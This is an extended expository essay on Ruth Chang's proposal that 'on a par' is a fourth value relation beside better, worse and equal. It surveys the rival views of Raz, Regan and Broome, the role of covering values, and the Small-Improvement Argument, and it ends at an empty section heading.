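# Parity as a fourth value relation beyond better, worse and equal

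## Better, worse, equal and the claim that there is a fourth relation

Parity is a proposed fourth value relation, in addition to better, worse and equally good. Two things are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. The idea belongs to value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what makes things good and how goods compare, and its main defender since the 1990s has been the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, starts from the question of who was more creative, Mozart or Michelangelo. Each was more creative than the other in some respects, and there is no obvious way to combine those respects to show that one was more creative overall. It doesn't seem right to call them exactly equal either, given how differently a composer and a sculptor create. Chang calls comparisons like this hard cases, and they are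 common. Other examples are a career in accounting against one in skydiving, an afternoon at the museum against a hike in the woods, and the duty to keep a promise against the duty not to cause needless pain.

Nearly everyone who writes about hard cases has assumed what Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis: if two things are comparable in value, then one of them is better or they are equally good. Carlson calls these "the obvious possibilities" in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*. Part of the appeal is that ordinary measurement works this way. If we compare two planks, either one is longer or they have the same length, and it is natural to expect beauty or creativity to behave like length. Standard decision theory likewise assumes that a person prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent. A utility function can represent only these three attitudes because it gives every option a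 number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Chang thinks the thesis is false. She holds that some pairs, plausibly including Mozart and Michelangelo, are comparable even though neither is better than the other and they are not equal.

### Four readings of a hard case

Suppose a panel of scholars has spent years studying Mozart and Michelangelo and still cannot say which was more creative. One explanation is that one artist was more creative, or the two were exactly equal, and the scholars don't know which. Chang calls people who explain hard cases this way epistemicists, and her example is the philosopher Donald Regan.

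Incomparabilists think there is no undiscovered fact about how Mozart and Michelangelo compare in creativity. On their view, neither was more creative, they were not equally creative, and no other comparison of the two is true. Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, is the best-known defender of this view.

The philosopher John Broome has proposed that the trouble comes from vague language. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for some in between it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. "More creative than" might be vague in the same way, with Mozart and Michelangelo as a borderline case. It would then be neither true nor false that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, or that they were equally creative.

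Parity is Chang's alternative. She agrees with the incomparabilists that the usual claims, that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, less creative or equally creative, are all false. She also agrees with the epistemicists that the two men are comparable. Parity and incomparability therefore differ only over whether anything further is true of how the men compare, which is why so much depends on what "comparable" means.

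Chang gave a plain version of her view in *Making hard choices*, an October 2026 interview in New Philosopher. Choosing between life as a lumberjack and life as a journalist seems hard because the person choosing lacks many relevant facts. But she argues that a god or an AI that knew every detail of both lives would still find the choice hard, because the lives are very different and neither is best. This argument is a good way to distinguish parity from ignorance, but it doesn't distinguish parity from incomparability or vagueness. Incomparabilists also hold that omniscience would not produce a comparison, and if Broome's kind of vagueness is real, a god who knew the number of hairs on every head would still face borderline cases of "bald".

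Whether hard cases are treated as incomparable or on a par has practical consequences. In *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, Boot (2008) describes a disagreement between Raz and Chang about options of which neither is better and which are not equally good. Raz thinks reason cannot guide a choice between them, while Chang thinks many such options are on a par and that reason can still guide the choice. Chang holds that a choice is justified only if the options are comparable. Anyone who accepts that premise, and thinks hard cases are both common and incomparable, must conclude that many ordinary decisions, such as which career to pursue or how to spend a Sunday, cannot be rationally justified.

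### Whether the dispute is only about words

Several philosophers define "incomparable" as "neither better, nor worse, nor equally good". That makes parity easy to dismiss, because the Trichotomy Thesis is then true and parity impossible by definition, and Chang has merely given a new name to some of the pairs that everyone else calls incomparable.

Chang answers by imagining a "dichotomist", a philosopher who recognises only "better than" and "worse than" and calls every other pair incomparable. The dichotomist says that two equally good things cannot be compared. Most people would think the dichotomist has made a mistake by overlooking a relation, not just chosen a different vocabulary. But it can only be a mistake if people already have a notion of comparability that isn't tied to a fixed list of relations. If they do, it makes sense to ask whether defenders of the Trichotomy Thesis have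 overlooked a relation too.

The analogy is a good reply to the charge of wordplay, but it does not support parity itself. Anyone can refute the dichotomist by pointing to an undisputed pair of equals, such as two identical prints from the same plate. Chang cannot defend parity in the same way and needs an argument, because every candidate pair can also be explained by ignorance, incomparability or vagueness.

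One way Chang gives the intuitive notion some content is by distinguishing positive from negative value relations. A positive relation, such as "better than", "at least as good as" or "a whole lot worse than", describes how two things are related. A negative relation, such as "not worse than" or "neither better than nor equal to", describes only how they are not related. Two things are comparable if at least one positive relation holds between them and incomparable if only negative ones do. This distinction lets both sides state their disagreement without begging the question. The traditional view is that whenever any positive relation holds, one of "better", "worse" and "equally good" holds, and Chang denies this.

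In their revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) note that "positive value relation" has no clear definition and that writers rely on an intuitive grasp of it. "On a par" is phrased as a positive relation, but Chang usually explains it with a series of negatives plus the word "comparable", so a sceptic can fairly ask what the affirmative part consists of.

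Chang's other device is the idea of an evaluative difference. On this view, things are comparable when there is some difference in value between them, and a difference of zero counts, just as zero counts as a number. Equally good things differ by zero, while incomparable things have no difference, not even zero. In the *Introduction* to her 1997 collection on the subject, Chang uses this idea to sketch parity. A difference can have a size or be zero, and it can favour one side (she calls it "biased") or favour neither. If A is better than B, the difference has a size and favours A. If they are equally good, it is zero and favours neither. Parity is the remaining combination, a difference that has a size but favours neither side.

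Differences of that kind are familiar outside ethics. The absolute difference between 3 and 5 is 2, whichever number comes first, and London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart in either direction. Chang grants that in everyday examples a directed difference underlies the neutral one, as 5 is larger than 3. She proposes that in matters of value there can be a neutral difference with no directed difference underlying it. Her sketch depends on this proposal, and the examples of numbers and distances cannot support it, because in them a directed difference does underlie the neutral one.

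Chang also offers a picture, adapted from the philosopher Adam Morton. In it, A is at the top of a diamond, C is at the bottom, and B₁ and B₂ are at the left and right corners. Each edge connects a better item to a worse one below it. In Morton's version no line joins B₁ to B₂, so they are incomparable. Chang adds a horizontal line between them, whose length represents how much they differ on an axis that has nothing to do with better and worse. Although B₁ and B₂ are at the same height, they are not equal, because equals have no distance between them. The picture makes parity easy to imagine, but it does not show that any real pair of goods is arranged like B₁ and B₂. In that essay Chang calls her account brief and intuitive and says that she cannot give a full defence there.

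Some critics think that natural language itself, rather than any stipulated definition, settles the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl (2023) for the view that natural language leaves no room for cases in which none of the three standard relations holds. One way to argue for this view is to hold that, as a matter of logic, if two things can be compared using an adjective such as "tall" or "creative", one of them must match or exceed the other in that respect. If that were right, Mozart would be at least as creative as Michelangelo or the other way round, and both parity and incomparability would be impossible. Anyone who uses this argument against Chang therefore has to reject Raz's position too.

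### Incommensurable, incomparable, noncomparable

Much of the literature uses the term "incommensurability", but writers mean different things by it. The word originally referred to the lack of a common unit, as when the Pythagoreans found that no unit measures both the side of a square and its diagonal in whole numbers. Chang keeps to this sense in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, where two things are incommensurable with respect to some value if no scale of units measures how much of it each has. Even without such a scale, people make many comparisons with complete confidence. Achieving a lifetime's ambition contributes far more to a good life than eating a gourmet meal, but nobody supposes that it contributes 9.23 more units of flourishing.

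Two things are incomparable if no positive relation holds between them, which is a far stronger claim than that they are incommensurable. Some writers, including Raz, use the two words interchangeably. Andersson and Hsieh call two things "incommensurable" whenever neither is better and they are not equally good, so they count both parity and incomparability as kinds of incommensurability. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from these differences in usage. Chang's own usage has also changed slightly. In 1997 she defined two things as incomparable if it is *not true* of any positive relation that it holds between them. This deliberately covered Broome's borderline cases, where the claim that a relation holds is neither true nor false. By 2002 she was treating incomparability and vagueness as separate rivals to parity.

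Two things are noncomparable when the value in question doesn't apply to at least one of them. Fried eggs and the number nine can't be ranked by beauty of sound, and it would be odd to call the pair a hard case. Michelangelo never gave a musical performance, so he and Mozart are noncomparable with respect to success in musical performance. Creativity applies to both, so we can ask how they compare in creativity. The example shows why a comparison always needs a stated respect, which Chang calls a covering value. Chang argues that no practical choice ever depends on noncomparability.

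### Where the idea came from

The pattern of judgment behind parity was described before it had that name. A person has no preference between two options, one of them gets slightly better, and the person still doesn't prefer it to the other. The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at this in 1954, R. Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974 in terms of preference and indifference.

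In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) applied the pattern to how good things are. He imagines a novelist and two poets competing for a literary prize. The novelist and the First Poet are "in the same league", and neither is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but it doesn't follow that the Second is better than the novelist. Parfit called this rough comparability. He insisted that it isn't always due to ignorance, and that Proust and Keats, for example, could not be ranked exactly even in principle. He used the idea in population ethics to resist a chain of reasoning that ends with a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living.

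Two books published in 1986 interpreted the same pattern differently. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz compared a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist and concluded that such options are incomparable. In *Well-Being*, James Griffin spoke of "rough equality" instead. It is hard to tell what Griffin meant. Chang at first counted him as an ally but later suspected that he meant a kind of indeterminacy, and Andersson and Hsieh cite *Well-Being* both for rough equality and for the vagueness reading.

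Chang's own version began in a class of Parfit's at Oxford, where she offered what she thought was a neat solution to a problem he had posed. It turned out to resemble an idea of his, and after a few letters she dropped her thesis topic to work on this one. The resulting doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (Chang 1997), already argues for a fourth relation called "on a par". Her edited collection came out the same year, with Raz, Griffin, Broome and Regan among the contributors. Most later writers discuss the version in her 2002 article.

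Chang for some time hoped that parity and Parfit's rough comparability were the same thing, but she has since decided that they aren't. On her reading, Parfit gives up only the demand for exact units. One thing can be imprecisely better than another, or the two can be imprecisely equal, but better, worse and equal still cover all the possibilities. Parity is supposed to be a separate relation, not a blurred form of equality. Andersson and Hsieh find Parfit's notion too elusive to say for certain how far it differs from parity.

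### An argument by elimination

Chang's 2002 case for parity has three stages. First, she argues that for some pairs none of "better", "worse" and "equally good" holds, which is meant to rule out the possibility that one of them holds and we don't know which. Her evidence is judgments about particular cases, especially judgments that slightly improving one option does not make it better than the other. Experiments on how people make hard comparisons bear on whether those judgments are as common as she supposes. Second, she argues against the incomparabilists that some of these pairs are comparable, using chains of small changes that lead from an obviously comparable pair to a hard one. Both arguments uncomfortably resemble the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to destroy the heap but finally leaves a single grain. So, third, she argues that hard cases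 behave differently from borderline cases of vague words, based on comparisons between the two. Someone who accepts only the first stage and keeps the Trichotomy Thesis arrives at Raz's view that the pairs are incomparable.

Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would show only that some further positive relation exists, not what that relation is like. Chang describes the argument as half of the case and says that it is "not meant to bring skeptics to their knees". The other half is to explain what the relation is and what role it can play. Formal models matter there because they test whether a fourth relation can be stated consistently and kept distinct from the other three. The demands of rational choice matter too, because a relation that gave people no guidance on how to choose would be hard to distinguish in practice from incomparability.

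## Covering values and what a comparison is relative to

Mozart and Michelangelo are candidates for parity in creativity, not in general. For Chang, "better" always relates two items and a covering value, so that X is better than Y with respect to V. The claim that philosophy is better than pushpin, an old children's game, is incomplete, because philosophy may be better for gaining understanding but worse for relaxing or training hand-eye coordination. Chang compares this to "greater": one rod can be greater than another in length, mass or conductivity, but it makes no sense to call it simply greater.

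Almost any consideration can be a covering value. Chang's examples include moral goodness, beauty, efficiency, dishonour and pleasingness to one's grandmother. Some words already contain a covering value, so "kinder" means "better with respect to kindness". Most covering values have parts, which Chang calls contributory values. Philosophical talent, for instance, includes originality, insight and clarity of thought. Hard cases come from these parts, since one philosopher can be more original and another clearer.

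Some philosophers call things good without any V. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* calls this goodness simpliciter, and traditional utilitarians appeal to it. In her doctoral thesis, Chang replies that people who think "better" just means "produces more happiness" still have a V, namely happiness. She says something similar to those who think value comes down to preference. Suppose a woman prefers skiing to hiking because it is more fun, hiking to a trip to the Bahamas because it is cheaper, and the Bahamas to skiing because it is more exotic. Her preferences seem to go in a circle, but she isn't inconsistent, because the respect changes each time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson and Andersson also hold that a comparison without a V makes no sense. A utilitarian could probably accept this and say that V is always the same. The argument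 for parity would be unaffected, since it only needs V to stay the same throughout.

If V changes, the verdict can change too. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Slote in which a poor family comes to a hotel looking for shelter. The manager gives them an ordinary room that he thinks is good enough, though he knows the presidential suite is better. Rabinowicz thinks we confuse two covering values if we take such cases to show that people may reasonably prefer something worse, provided it is good enough. The suite is better as an accommodation, but as a shelter the ordinary room is at least as good as the suite, or on a par with it.

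Chang's example of a piano competition suggests a limit on justifying a choice by switching to a different V, as the manager does in moving from accommodation to shelter. The judge must give the prize to Anastice or Beatrice for musical talent. If he can't compare them in talent, he may decide by delightful phrasing, or by who would please the sponsor, who is Anastice's uncle. He can then justify a choice, but he is no longer making the choice he was asked to make. Chang adds in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* that people can be right or wrong about which V a situation calls for. A marathon runner who sees a stranger drowning and thinks that only her own well-being matters has made a mistake before she compares anything. Nearly everyone will agree about the runner, but the hotel case is less clear, and Slote could insist that the manager ought to be asking about accommodation.

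### Goods of very different kinds

Chalk and cheese are easy to compare once we specify a covering value V. For example, cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift. The saying that you can't compare them has a more serious version, that some goods are too different in kind to compare overall. Raz says this about novels and war films, which belong to different genres. Thomas Nagel divides values into six types, including rights, utility and self-interest, and thinks that conflicts between types can produce genuine dilemmas.

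Chang replies with what she calls the nominal-notable argument. A "notable" example of a value is an exceptionally fine one, and a "nominal" example is an exceptionally poor one. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable in creativity because they were creative in such different ways. Talentlessi, a very bad painter, has the same kinds of creativity as Michelangelo, such as technical skill, but hardly any of each. Mozart therefore differs in kind from Talentlessi just as he does from Michelangelo, so if difference in kind were enough for incomparability, Mozart and Talentlessi would be incomparable too. But Mozart was obviously more creative than Talentlessi, so difference in kind can't be what makes two artists incomparable.

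The same kind of example counts against the idea that two options are incomparable whenever each is better in some respect. Commuting by train is more relaxing than driving in one respect, because you avoid traffic, and less relaxing in another if the car is more reliable. If bad tracks make train arrival times unpredictable, the train is clearly less relaxing overall, even though you still avoid the traffic.

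I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

 a good argument against a simple claim, but it leaves a more careful one standing. Someone can say that difference in kind prevents comparison only when neither option is far ahead. Chang thinks that making an exception for lopsided pairs like Mozart and Talentlessi would probably be ad hoc. It doesn't look ad hoc to me: a big enough gap can settle a comparison between very different things even if a small one can't. To show that Mozart and Michelangelo themselves are comparable, Chang needs a further argument, and she builds it from a chain of artists that runs from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo.

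### Could a covering value be just a list?

In many hard cases it is difficult to say what the covering value is. People choosing a career care about the salary, how interesting the work is, whether they like the people in the field and how much time it leaves for their family, and there may be no single value that combines these. Chang says in her 2002 article that this doesn't matter, because we can stipulate a covering value, "goodness as a career", that is just a list of the relevant considerations. A particular career as a janitor can still be worse, with respect to that list, than a particular career as a philosopher. She needs the list only to make sure that every comparison in an argument uses the same respects.

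A list of items settles how the philosopher's and the janitor's careers compare if the philosopher's is ahead on every item. Chang (2004) accepts in *All Things Considered* that such a verdict needs no covering value beyond the items themselves. But if the janitor has more time for his family, the answer depends on how much family time matters relative to interesting work, and the list doesn't include that.

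Chang illustrates the problem in her essay on morality and well-being. A philosophy department has to choose between Dee, a first-rate philosopher but mediocre teacher, and Ee, a first-rate teacher but only an okay philosopher. Dee seems the better choice at a research university, and Ee at a teaching college. The list of values, philosophical talent and teaching ability, is the same in both cases, so something other than the list must explain why the verdicts differ.

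One could reply that the list isn't the same, because a teaching college brings in some further value. Chang answers that even God couldn't choose between a candidate with technical prowess and one with an easygoing teaching style if he were told nothing about the circumstances, because there is no fact about how the two values weigh against each other apart from circumstances. The philosopher Okapal objects that this begs the question, since Chang's reason is the conclusion she wants to establish. He seems to be right. Someone who thinks values have fixed weights will say that God knows the weights, so a bare list could settle a comparison.

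Another option is to stipulate weights for the items on the list. Chang's example is a person who decides that the best evening has one part higher learning to two parts puerile humour, and so reads a chapter of Kant and then watches *Fawlty Towers*. This settles the matter but leaves nothing to disagree about. If a beauty contest has stipulated weights for talent and poise, a person who says that poise should count double isn't mistaken; she wants a different contest. Philosophers on an appointments committee do disagree about how much originality matters, and Chang thinks they can do so only because they share some idea of philosophical talent that goes beyond any particular set of weights. She compares a value like this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the monkey goes next to the elephant because of the picture the pieces form.

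She admits that nobody has a good account of what this "picture" is, even for familiar values like beauty. Still, I think she needs it. If V is only a list, a critic can easily explain hard cases by saying that neither career is better because nobody has said how much each item counts. Such cases would then be unfinished questions rather than examples of a fourth value relation. A list is enough to keep an argument on the same subject, but a convincing case of parity needs a V that is more than a list.

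### Morality against self-interest

Suppose you can donate your year-end bonus to Oxfam or put it into your retirement savings. Donating is better morally and saving is better for you, but it is unclear what value would determine which is better overall. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw no way to combine moral and self-interested considerations, and concluded that practical reason was divided.

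Chang thinks that there is a covering value here but that it has no name. She first considers a philosophy department choosing between Aye, who is very original but knows little history, and Bea, who is unoriginal and slightly better on history. The department should clearly hire Aye, and the obvious explanation is that Aye has more philosophical talent, a value that includes both originality and historical sensitivity. It seems equally clear that the marathon runner should stop to save the drowning stranger, even though she is in the lead and will lose if she stops. Chang suggests that if a more comprehensive value explains the first verdict, one could also explain the second.

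The lack of a name is a weak objection. Chang points out that people had no name for sexual harassment until a few decades ago, and that Aristotle thought several virtues and vices were nameless. In her view, "all things considered" is a placeholder for different values in different choices, many of them nameless.

The argument from easy cases is weaker here than it was for Mozart. Mozart is a notable example of creativity and Talentlessi a nominal one, so Mozart is more creative by definition. Saving a stranger from terrible suffering is notable by moral standards, while avoiding a small inconvenience is nominal by the standards of self-interest. Because these standards differ, the definitions don't make the first act better overall, and Chang has to rely on the judgment that it is. Almost everyone shares that judgment, and as she says, Sidgwick gave no argument against it. But people can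 agree that the runner should stop without agreeing that a further value explains why.

Okapal favours a rival explanation in the tradition of the philosopher W. D. Ross. On this view people have several basic principles and must use judgment to balance them when they conflict. The judgment doesn't rely on any further value. Chang would ask what makes one balance correct and another incorrect. That is a fair question, but her appeal to a nameless value whose "unity" nobody can explain doesn't answer it very well either. In *All Things Considered* she claims only that her view deserves to be taken seriously, and her argument supports about that much.

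Chang doesn't think that every pair of values has a further value covering both. Her test is whether it makes sense to compare even a very bad example of one with a very good example of the other. Someone who drinks milk sloppily isn't worse, in any shared respect, than someone who turns the pages of a book with great elegance, so no value includes both skills. She also doubts that a single supervalue includes all the others, which makes it hard to say what covering value could apply to something as large as a whole future.

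Chang also considers choices where no V exists. She imagines someone choosing a birthday present, either a handsome copy of *Pride and Prejudice* or an elegant chiffon scarf, and asking which is intrinsically better. She thinks that no value covers the intrinsic merits of both, so the buyer should ask something else, such as which one his friend would like. Her reason is that rationality can't require a comparison that is bound to fail. This is sensible advice about presents, but it makes the general claim very hard to test, because any choice without a covering value is then treated as misdescribed.

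### Does a justified choice need comparable options?

This matters to Chang because she holds that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable with respect to the V that governs it, a view she calls comparativism. If the judge gives the prize to Anastice, Beatrice can demand a reason, and Anastice's delightful phrasing isn't a good enough reason if Beatrice was the better musician overall. If the two are incomparable in talent, Chang thinks that no choice between them on grounds of talent can be justified. She still defended the importance of incomparability for practical reason in a later handbook chapter, *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*.

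Several contributors to her 1997 volume disagree. Raz thinks that reason rules out some options and the will picks among the eligible ones that remain. Michael Stocker thinks that "this is good" can be reason enough, whether or not something else is better. Elizabeth Anderson holds that goods can differ in status, and that someone who has to choose between a friendship and her mother's life should go by her obligations rather than weigh one against the other. Steven Lukes says that a monk who chooses celibacy is making a sacrifice, and that we misunderstand him if we describe him as comparing two lifestyles.

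Chang replies to Anderson that people who talk of status are often making an unstated comparison. People who refuse to compare friendship with money usually think friendship is worth far more, and if it is worth more, the two are comparable. This reply is convincing about money but less so about a friendship and a mother's life, neither of which is a mere means to something else.

She also has two arguments meant for everyone who rejects comparativism. The first is about trading drinks. Suppose that a cup of hot tea and a cup of coffee are incomparable in taste, and that you may justifiably swap the tea for the coffee. Someone then offers you lukewarm tea, which is also incomparable with the coffee, and you swap again. Each trade was justified, but you have ended up with worse tea than you started with. Anyone who thinks people can justifiably choose between incomparable options has to explain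 what is wrong with this. But Chang has to explain it too. If the coffee is on a par with both cups of tea, and you may choose either of two things on a par, you can make the same trades.

Her second argument distinguishes a reason from whatever gives the reason its force. In logic, premises support a conclusion because of a rule of inference that is not itself a premise. Similarly, "dinner will be fun" can be your reason for going out instead of grading papers, even though it doesn't mention the papers. But it won't justify going out if dinner will be mildly amusing and the papers will be hilarious. Or suppose you have promised to attend both a friend's wedding and your uncle's funeral. The duty to keep promises can't justify going to the wedding if going to the funeral would fulfil that duty better. Chang concludes that reasons get their justifying force from a comparison of the options.

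These examples show something weaker. In each, the reason fails because the other option is better, as we would expect if a choice were justified whenever no alternative is better. Incomparable options pass that test, and Raz could say that his eligible options do too. Chang answers that eligibility is itself a kind of comparison, since each eligible option is as eligible as the others, and that this positive fact justifies the choice. But if equal eligibility counts as a comparison, two careers could be incomparable as careers and still be equally eligible. A person could then justify choosing either one without appealing to parity.

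## Evidence from small improvements

Raz and Chang can disagree about how to choose between two careers only if, for some pairs of careers, neither is better and they aren't equally good. The main evidence for such pairs is what Chang calls the Small-Improvement Argument. Raz and others used it to defend incomparability, and Chang considers it their strongest argument. She accepts it too, as a first step towards parity.

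Take two options, A and B, and a slightly improved version of A called A+. The argument has three premises, all about the same covering value:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts premise 3. So A and B aren't equally good. Neither is better than the other, by premise 1, so none of the three standard relations holds between them.

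Chang's main example is a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher. She asks us to fill in the details so that it is as plausible as possible that neither is better as a career. If the lawyer's salary then rises by $1,000, the legal career is a little better than it was, but it doesn't seem to follow that it is better than the philosophical one. If the two had been exactly equal, the extra $1,000 would have made the legal career better. Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, tells the same story about a banker and an artist, with a bank that offers another $500 a month. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, applies the argument to Mozart and Michelangelo. If Mozart had lived a little longer and written another Requiem and a couple more operas, he would have been a slightly better artist than he was, but that doesn't seem to make him better than Michelangelo.

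Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner objected that the extra money makes the lawyer's job a better *legal* career, not a better career. The covering value would then change between the premises, and the argument would fail. Chang replies by comparing a career in public interest law with one in corporate law, both as legal careers. If neither is better, adding $1,000 to the public interest lawyer's salary still doesn't seem to make hers the better one. The objection is also a little odd, since Chang lists salary among the things that make a career good.

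### Could the careers be equal after all?

The argument relies on the principle that if A+ is better than A, and A and B are equally good, then A+ is better than B. Decision theorists call the version for preferences PI-transitivity (P for preference, I for indifference). Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) prove in *Small amendment arguments* that, given the three premises, the conclusion follows if and only if PI-transitivity holds among the three options.

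Some writers have claimed that the argument doesn't need the principle, because logic allows us to substitute equals for equals. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that logic allows this substitution only for identical things. A legal career and a philosophical career aren't identical, even if they are equally good.

Raleigh reverses the argument by keeping the three premises and assuming that one of the standard relations always holds. Premise 1 then implies that the two careers are equally good. The improved legal career is better than the original legal career, which is equal to the philosophical career, but it isn't better than the philosophical career. PI-transitivity is therefore false, and without it the argument can't show that the careers aren't equal. So the premises alone don't settle whether to reject PI-transitivity or the assumption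 that one of the three relations always holds. Raleigh concludes that the choice depends on which has more independent support.

Ronald de Sousa gave a version of the small-improvement argument in 1974. He describes a woman who is indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so by the usual axioms she should prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she doesn't. De Sousa notes that this looks like a violation of the transitivity of indifference, but says he would prefer to call the alternatives incomparable.

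Raleigh is right about the logic, but PI-transitivity is much harder to give up for value than for preference. Suppose a teacher says that two essays are equally good and that a third is better than the first but not better than the second. Most people would think she meant something looser than "equally good", like "about as good". But a person who says she is indifferent between two options may only mean that she would accept either, and it is less obvious that this attitude has to be transitive.

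Giving up PI-transitivity alone doesn't save the assumption either. van Hees and colleagues consider a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency, which forbids a chain of "at least as good as" steps from leading up from an option to one that is better than it. Suppose we say that the original legal career and the philosophical career are equal. How does the philosophical career compare with the improved legal career? By premise 3, the improved legal career isn't better. If the philosophical career were at least as good as the improved legal career, we would have this chain:

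original legal career ≥ philosophical career ≥ improved legal career

But the improved legal career is better than the original, so the condition rules out the chain. Then none of the three standard relations can hold between the improved legal career and the philosophical career, and the gap has only moved from one pair to another.

Someone who wants better, worse and equal to cover every pair must therefore accept the chain. She could say that the philosophical career is equal to both legal careers even though one legal career is better than the other. Van Hees and colleagues point out that this still allows a sensible choice, since no option is better than the philosophical career or the improved legal career. They conclude that the argument doesn't necessarily threaten rational choice. But this "equality" isn't transitive, so it loses most of what "equal" meant. It links the philosophical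 career to both legal careers without linking the legal careers to each other, which is the pattern Rabinowicz describes for parity.

### Maybe we just don't know

The epistemicist Donald Regan accepts PI-transitivity and thinks one of the three relations always holds. He therefore denies that anyone could be justified in believing all three premises at once. If the improved legal career isn't better than the philosophical career, then the philosophical career is at least as good as it, and so better than the original legal career. That contradicts premise 1. In Regan's view, a rational person should judge only that she is uncertain how the two careers compare. Christopher Gowans made the same objection to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had used the argument to compare the strength of moral requirements.

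The objection is simple and powerful, as Chang says, because the cases that best fit the premises are also the ones people find hardest to judge. It depends on a distinction that is easy to miss, between saying that the improved legal career isn't better, which is a claim about the careers, and saying that one can't tell whether it is better, which is a claim about one's own knowledge. Chang asks whether the first career *necessarily* becomes better when we add $1,000, and a reader who says no may only mean that she can't tell.

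Chang answers Regan's objection with an example about taste. Suppose you compare a cup of Sumatra Gold coffee, which is sharp and pungent, with a cup of Pearl Jasmine tea, which is soothing and fragrant, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the jasmine would taste better than the first cup of tea, but you judge that it wouldn't taste better than the coffee. Chang argues that ignorance doesn't explain these judgments, because you have tasted the drinks and have authority over what tastes better to you. To maintain the objection, Regan would have to say that you can't know which of two drinks you find tastier.

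Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that you might be wrong about how coffee and tea compare because your memory of the coffee has faded by the time you drink the tea, as he had found with whiskeys. Chang replies that we can instead use two dresses, one blue and one red, seen side by side. She concedes that people can be wrong about tiny differences in taste, since an added grain of sugar may make a drink sweeter without anyone noticing. But she says coffee and tea have a definite and perceptible difference in taste.

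That reply is a bit too quick. Anyone can perceive the difference in flavour, but the argument is about which drink is *tastier*. A drinker may notice that one cup of jasmine is slightly nicer than another because the cups are so alike, but she might not notice an equally slight advantage of jasmine over coffee. If how tasty a drink is to her is just a matter of how she judges it, she can't make this kind of mistake and Chang's example works. If it is a matter of something else, such as how much pleasure she gets, Regan still has a possible reply.

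Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, gives similar examples involving desserts and pains. You may find neither rocky road ice cream nor mango sorbet tastier than the other, even after adding marshmallows to the ice cream. The sharp pain of a papercut may hurt neither more nor less than a few minutes of a dull headache, without hurting exactly as much. She admits that these examples are limited, because people have authority over how things taste or feel to them but not over which career is better or which policy is more just. One good example is enough to show that sometimes none of the three relations holds, but not that this happens in the cases people care about most.

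### The appointments committee

For cases where we lack that authority, Chang imagines a philosophy department comparing two candidates for a vacant chair. She again calls them Aye and Bea, but here neither has an obvious advantage. Because future work is hard to predict, the committee asks only who has shown more philosophical talent in her writings to date. The members read everything, debate it at length, ask for opinions from around the world and dissect the letters of recommendation. They conclude that neither has shown more talent than the other. Chang thinks this long investigation has given them positive evidence that neither candidate is better, so they are not simply uncertain.

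It is evidence, but perhaps not for premise 1. Suppose a kitchen scale that shows only whole grams reads 200 grams for each of two stones. We glue a chip weighing a hundredth of a gram to the first stone, and the readings don't change. We know that the first stone is now heavier than it was, and we have positive evidence, from a working scale, that neither stone is much heavier than the other. But we would be wrong to conclude that the stones are neither equal nor unequal in weight. Regan can say that the committee, like the scale, can rule out a large difference in talent but not a small one.

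Chang could reply that the comparison with stones assumes what is at issue. A finer scale would show how the stones' weights compare, whereas there may be no finer instrument for philosophical talent because there may be nothing further to measure. That's possible, but it is the conclusion she is arguing for, and the committee's experience can't establish it. The example makes her view seem natural, since committees sometimes say "neither is better" and mean it.

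Her 2012 article defends a more modest kind of knowledge, which she calls practical certainty. If you are walking to the bus and are fairly sure you turned off the kitchen lights, you are certain enough to keep walking, because only a bit of electricity is at stake. You'd need to be surer about a gas stove. Chang thinks we can also be practically certain about what matters in a hard choice. If we couldn't, she argues, we might as well flip a coin instead of agonizing over careers.

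Practical certainty allows for small errors, but the Small-Improvement Argument is about small differences. Someone can be practically certain that neither career is much better than the other and have no idea whether one is better by an amount worth $1,000. Careful thought would still have been worthwhile, because it could have revealed that one of them was a terrible choice. Chang says that her grounds for rejecting the ignorance view are not conclusive, and she invites unpersuaded readers to grant the rejection for the sake of argument.

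### Does the objector owe an explanation?

Chang also objects that if one of the three relations always holds, as Regan claims, then people who judge that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal are always wrong. She calls this an error theory, and she thinks it becomes less plausible the more common and systematic the judgments are. One or two odd judgments could easily be mistakes, but these judgments recur when people compare artists, careers and philosophers, and that pattern needs an explanation.

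Chang considers two explanations of why people might go wrong. One is that they go wrong for a different reason in each case, but then it is puzzling that the result is always the same. The other is that they make one philosophical mistake, assuming that if nobody can find out which option is better, neither is. Chang replies that the committee wasn't reasoning from a lack of evidence, because it believed it had found evidence that neither was better.

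But the kitchen scale suggests a simpler mistake, in which people look carefully, find no difference, and conclude that there is none. They have positive evidence but draw too strong a conclusion from it. This would also explain why the mistake is systematic, since comparisons between very different things are always imprecise. So Regan can probably meet Chang's demand. How much there is to explain depends on how often people make these judgments, which is partly an experimental question.

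### A version without particular judgments

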